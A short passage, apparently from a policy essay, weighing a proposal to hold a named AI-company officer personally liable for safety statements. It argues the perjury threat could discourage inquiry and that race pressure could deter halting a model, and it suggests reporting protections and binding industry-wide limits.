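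The threat of perjury could give executives a reason not to ask about problems, much as punishing nurses for errors discourages reporting. A safer version would punish false statements but protect an executive who promptly reports bad news. Naming an officer also doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals. An officer who can stop a model may hesitate to do so if they expect competitors to carry on, so the duty would work better alongside a waiting period or a limit that binds every developer.
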